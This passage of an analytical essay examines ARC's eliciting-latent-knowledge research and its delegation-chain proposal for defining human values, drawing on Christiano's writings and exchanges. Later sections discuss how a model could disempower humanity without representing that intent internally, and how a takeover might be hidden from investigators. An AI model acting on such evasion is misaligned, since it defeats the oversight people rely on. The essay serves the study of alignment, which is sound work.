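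The parity reply is therefore doubtful if it means that the risks are the same as before AI. But people who reject ARC's chain may not be able to keep living as they did before AI. They may face the same rapid change with no say over its pace, and have to rely on a bucket brigade anyway. The chain could be riskier than life in 2021 and still be the safest option available.

### A process in place of an ideal

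ARC's reply replaces an ideal judge with a process that people have reason to trust. Nobody then has to know what every life is like, a requirement that Sobel's judge could not meet. But the process still needs a standard, because without one no step could count as a mistake. If whatever the last delegate concludes is right by definition, every chain is intact and the 48% figure is meaningless. ARC doesn't take this view, since it writes of errors, of going off the rails and of reaching good conclusions.

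The standard for good reflection may not need to be written down, just as H₀ can judge whether a day is safe without defining "safe". She knows that a head injury, a threat or a week without sleep is a bad reason to change her mind, and that meeting the people her decision affects is usually a good one. Each delegate can apply and refine this knowledge. It would cover a great many cases, probably including most of those people worried about before AI existed.

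Suppose a novel would turn an altruist, H₀, into an egoist, H₁. H₀ would see this change as corruption, while H₁ thinks the novel opened her eyes. If H₀ doesn't foresee the novel's effect and chooses a successor who has read it, H₁ makes the next choice and H₀ has no further say. The recursion therefore contains an account of good reflection, in which a later self has better judgement as long as an earlier self chose her. People usually live by this rule, but they make exceptions. Someone with early dementia may write instructions that she wants her doctors to follow whatever she says later, and many people think the doctors should. Deciding when to make such an exception requires a view about which changes of mind deserve respect.

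M may be able to postpone resolving the disagreement. The altruist and the egoist both want to be alive, free and well supplied next year, so M can keep either of them safe and gather resources without knowing which of them is right. A process without a theory of ideal reflection may be enough for that period. The disagreement becomes urgent when M has to do something irreversible, such as settling distant solar systems with one kind of mind instead of another. If M predicted that 52% of the possible chains would end in approval and 48% in horror, that alone would not determine whether M should go ahead.

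## What ARC's researchers themselves doubted

ARC claimed much less for the delegation chain than the objections so far might suggest. Its researchers had some doubts about whether the reduction is valid, meaning whether true answers and safe people would be enough even if an AI could supply both. They also doubted whether anyone could build the parts, which is a separate question because a valid reduction can still leave people with problems they can't solve. ARC later worked mostly on other things, which is weak evidence of what anyone there had come to believe.

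### The 2012 version

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state a goal of this kind exactly. As he later explained to Wei Dai, he wanted code that would output the value of an outcome if run for an extremely long time. Nobody would ever run it, so an AI would have to reason about what the output would be, much as mathematicians reason about numbers too large to write down.

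In the abstract, Christiano writes that he doesn't think the proposal is "an adequate solution to the AI control problem". He does claim that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He may have added this assessment some time after first posting the piece, since he writes about the piece in the past tense.

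The test is easy to pass. Cakey's goal fails because anyone who imagines a powerful Cakey can foresee the disaster, but a goal that would lead to a disaster nobody can foresee still passes.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes one way the 2012 version might go wrong. The code has to model somebody thinking about ethics for hundreds of subjective years, so the programmer must decide what to include in the model. If the person thinks best while walking or holding something, the model presumably needs a sense of touch and movement. Each choice is a decision about what matters to ethical reasoning, and after hundreds of years the conclusions could depend heavily on it. The essay concludes that the value decisions are "simply hidden in implementation decisions".

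Critics of the 2021 proposal make much the same complaint about "safe" and "uncorrupted". But the 2021 version avoids part of the problem because its delegates are people living in the world, so nobody has to design a place for them to think. M still influences their surroundings, but they can object to what it does.

### What the 2021 report claims

Christiano and colleagues write that their definition of a utility function is not meant to be fully precise "or to necessarily be desirable". They hoped to discuss it in much more detail in later articles. Still, they think there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They expect good outcomes if the AI is as smart as its unaligned rivals, is minimally competent at reasoning about people, and answers questions about predicted futures honestly.

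The disclaimer covers one particular procedure, so it is compatible with the optimism that something like that procedure could work.

They also give a methodological reason to start with narrow elicitation, which would hold even if people eventually needed the ambitious kind. They suggest that most readers should focus on this reason. Anyone who wants a reporter that can detect hidden influences on her judgement will also want one that can tell her whether the diamond is in the room. If the reduction turned out to be invalid, work on the second reporter could still help with the first.

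Whether narrow elicitation is sufficient matters more when researchers have to choose between methods. Suppose one method answers plain questions reliably but could never detect manipulation, while another is less reliable today but might eventually do both. The reliable method is the better choice if narrow elicitation is enough, but it may be a dead end if it isn't. Christiano and colleagues accept that researchers may want to concentrate on methods that could grow into ambitious elicitation if nobody finds another way to deal with subtle manipulation. They thought their averaging idea was plausible enough not to reject the other methods yet. That decision requires much less evidence than putting M in charge of anything would.

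They also had no formal definition of "knows", although whether a reporter has failed depends on what the model knows. They suggested some signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the AI's computation that reliably tracks whether the diamond is there and helps the AI predict the footage. But they didn't know how to test for these signs in general, and they left the final decision to human judgement, an approach they called unsatisfactory.

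ARC's researchers use "know" roughly as H₀ uses "safe", by recognising clear cases. This works for research because every method they had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew the answer. They expected to make significant progress before the unclear cases mattered.

A harder problem may arise if the predictor trains models of its own. For example, it might train a small model of how objects in the vault collide so that it can predict the camera footage faster. The small model may then contain information that the reporter can't read from the rest of the predictor. The reporter would have to train a second reporter for the small model, and the obvious way to do that is to reward answers that a person would give, which could produce another human simulator. ARC's researchers try to avoid this because they want honest answers, but reducing training loss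 gives a model no incentive to do the same.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had "very little idea" how hard this would be. It might be straightforward once somebody had solved the basic problem, or it might contain most of the difficulty. But even a proof that it was hopeless wouldn't refute the reduction, which is about what people could do if they had honest answers.

### Why the delegates became real people

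When ARC invited questions about the report in December 2021, Wei Dai asked what was wrong with the 2012 version. Christiano's main concern, which Wei Dai had raised at the time of that version, was that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition of what it was supposed to want. A lesser concern was that the definition relied on hypothetical people very unlike anyone alive, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

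The new version uses questions that a capable AI should find easy. Some are simple predictions about people, and others are predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. The people in the chain live in the real world, where their AI defends them. Christiano would like them to be indistinguishable from people who will actually exist, so that nobody in the chain concludes from her surroundings that she must be one of the people responsible for working out the utility function.

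Wei Dai doubted that the new questions would all be easy. H₀ chooses from every world that M is considering, so the chain could lead to someone in a very improbable world. A power-seeking AI doesn't need to understand such people, because it only has to predict likely events. Christiano answered that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. He was "scared about very alien humans", partly because they are hard to predict and may behave strangely.

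Wei Dai also asked how M could get the last delegate's opinion about what to do today, since she may live centuries from now and be thinking about her own life. M could imagine copying her into a virtual room and explaining H₀'s situation, but the copy would then know that she wasn't in the real world, which is what Christiano wanted to avoid.

Christiano would prefer to ask each person only what she wants her own future to look like, much as she might tell her AI what to do next. But by then the AI may already be in an irreversibly bad position. If it failed to gather resources a century earlier, it won't be able to do what she asks. M should then return, in its reasoning, to the present and evaluate a different plan. She doesn't need to know that this is happening. M only has to detect that, in her world, it fails to do what people want.

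An invented example shows how this is meant to work and where it may fail. M can invest for the next century, or it can use everything up on comforts in the first ten years. In either case, a new disease appears at the end of the century, and people ask M to cure it. They rate M's performance at 8 out of 10 if it has invested and can cure the disease, but at 3 if it has used everything up and can't, so M chooses to invest.

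Now suppose the people in the second world realize that if they give M a 3, it will choose the other plan and they will never exist. They prefer existing with the disease to not existing, so they also answer 8. M no longer has a reason to invest, even though nobody has deceived it and it has predicted everyone's answers correctly.

Christiano raised this problem himself. "I don't really think the strong form of this can work out," he wrote, because people may become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad, yet not want to report it if reporting it means that they won't exist, and he thought it was unclear how to handle that. He also saw a risk that people asked to compare possible futures would look for signs of which one was theirs and prefer it. M would then lose its incentive to acquire resources, and Christiano feared that ARC could restore the incentive only by giving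 up the separation between judges and the people they judge, which is meant to prevent manipulation.

Even a perfect reporter wouldn't remove this problem, so the doubt is about the reduction itself. Christiano thought that many other ways of defining values had similar but more severe problems, and that some seemed to avoid them only by being vague about what "values" means. That may be a good reason to prefer his approach to the alternatives, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example.

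He told Wei Dai that the exercise was mostly meant to clarify what kinds of answers ARC needed from ELK, especially whether narrow approaches were worth exploring. ARC had looked into it "enough to feel more confident about exploring narrow approaches".

### Asking people who are alive now

Many readers still couldn't tell what ARC would do with a solution to ELK. In a review under ARC's announcement of the report, an entrant in ARC's ELK contest recalled people asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem and what else would need to be solved. The reviewer noted that Christiano had since addressed some of these questions in comments, including on another reader's post, *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*

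The main answer there, very probably by Christiano, doesn't mention a chain of delegates. ARC hopes to train AI systems on the question "How much do we like the actions proposed by this system?" If people knew everything the model knows, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. When the model knows more than people do, they would use ELK to learn the key facts before rating the action.

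Another participant answered by quoting the report's sketch of the delegation chain. Someone else called ELK a component of getting good human feedback, and pointed out that more ambitious elicitation leaves less to do afterwards. If a reporter had to make people truly understand a plan, a very simple way of acting on their opinions might suffice. By the same reasoning, narrow elicitation leaves more work for the rest of the procedure.

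Rating actions directly amounts to stopping the recursion before it starts. With N = 0, the last delegate is H₀ herself:

chosen action = the a in A for which V(H₀, a) is greatest

H₀ can't judge the distant future, but she can approve of actions that leave people alive, free and well supplied. Those people can then reflect for themselves, and M doesn't have to predict the result.

A commenter asked what would happen if the AI satisfied values that a person has but would rather not have. Some people, for instance, truly want to hurt others to get ahead, and would resist any attempt to change this. The reply, also very probably by Christiano, was that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while its actions preserved "option value", the benefit of keeping choices open. He added that ARC's kind of solution "isn't a substitute for people deciding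 how they want to reflect". He thought people should decide when and how to involve AI in that process, without being forced by competitive pressure. Every proposal he had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed "really bad" to him.

This keeps the reduction but drops M's prediction of how the reflection will end. Christiano replied that ELK would give people time to decide what they value. Some readers had taken it to be a stopgap that would protect people until researchers solved alignment in another way.

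Leaving the reflection to real people has a clear advantage over the simple recursion, which gives H₀ no way to withdraw her support. If M keeps asking them to rate its actions, they can change their minds, and M has to take that into account. People who won't criticise their own world are also less of a problem, because nobody's existence depends on how she rates an action M hasn't taken yet.

But the people rating M's actions now have to decide which options are worth keeping open. Suppose M proposes to flood a valley for a power station, which would leave later generations with income to spend however they like but without the valley. A narrow reporter could report how much the station would earn and which species would die out, but not whether the exchange leaves later generations with better options, because that depends on what they will want. People can make a reasonable guess about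 a single valley, but guessing would be much harder if M proposed a thousand such exchanges a day, or one that changed what kinds of people there would be.

The commenter's worry about cruelty also remains. A person who wants to hurt others may use the time and safety that AI gives her to get better at it. Christiano's answer lets her reconsider, but it leaves open what M should do for her in the meantime.

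### What Christiano claimed later

In December 2022, Christiano discussed alignment over Slack with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He outlined a plan in which people and AI assistants evaluate a random sample of a planning AI's decisions, well enough that any action the planner knows people "wouldn't like on reflection" would predictably get a low reward. He said his own work was about cases where the planner understands something about an action's consequences that the assistants don't use in their answers.

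The plan still refers to reflection but requires little of it. When Alfour questioned whether the evaluations would stay good, Christiano explained that by a good evaluation he meant one that gives a low ranking to a clever plan for permanently disempowering humanity. A person doesn't need centuries of thought to know that she would dislike such a plan.

Alfour imagined supervisors who can evaluate plans only up to a day ahead, and a planner that learns to plan years ahead. The planner proposes something whose harm comes late, and the supervisors approve it. Christiano asked for the mechanism, as he had with Soares, and expected that whatever taught the planner to look years ahead could teach the assistants too. Another reply would have been available under the delegation chain, where H₀ has to judge only the next day, but once people rate actions directly, someone has to judge the effects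 years later as well.

According to the summary published with the transcript, both men also accepted in principle that a model using a workspace as simple as pencil and paper could deliberately disempower everyone without having "any kind of internal representation of that fact". This would limit ELK, because a reporter that reads only the model's internal state would have nothing to report. In its 2021 report, ARC had considered models that work things out on paper and suggested also applying ELK to whatever procedure the model runs there, but it described its ideas as preliminary.

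A reader of *Christiano ARC and GA Conjecture discuss alignment cruxes* asked why Christiano and GA hadn't argued about whether narrow ELK would work, and whether this was because they both thought it was difficult or both thought it was likely to succeed. Since they didn't debate it, the discussion gives little evidence that Christiano had become more or less confident about it.

By 2026, Christiano was describing ARC's work as a backup. In *returning to arc*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the overall risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's most ambitious plans succeed, he thinks they would cut the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot", although he doesn't expect this to be obvious to others. These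 claims are about whether people stay in control, so they could all be true even if the delegation chain, or any other account of how people should reflect, were badly wrong.

In the comments, Christiano describes a check in which researchers ask their method for estimating a model's behaviour, "What's the chance that something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident?" That probability should rise sharply when a model tries to take over, unless the model can do so in a way an investigation would miss. To make evading investigation harder, researchers could ask what people would discover if they shut down all the AIs and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks reliable answers to questions like this would get people most of what they want, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

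The check needs very little agreement about values, because the investigators only have to recognise something horribly wrong when they find it. It would probably catch a coup, but it would be much less useful against the paperclip advertisement.

One commenter on the post objected that alignment isn't a property of a model. Whether an employee did what her manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected, and whether she could have asked. The commenter argued that no fact about a model's weights determines which of these matter. This is a strong objection to any plan to read "what the manager wanted" out of a neural network. It applies less to the 2021 proposal, because the reporter would only have to describe what the employee did and what happened next, and the manager could judge for himself, though he would still have to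 know what to ask.

Another commenter asked what would guarantee that a training objective built from explanations kept its intended meaning. Christiano replied that ARC was working on computations whose meaning is exactly defined, and would then move on to things people can observe. The "philosophically tangled" part comes when researchers want to refer to something behind the observations that they can't define well. His example was still the diamond, which they might describe as whatever causes certain regularities in what the cameras show. He had some thoughts about why this should work, but called them "far from a complete story". The 2021 sketch began by assuming this problem was solved, and his answer does not supply the solution that its argument from honest reports to a good future needs.
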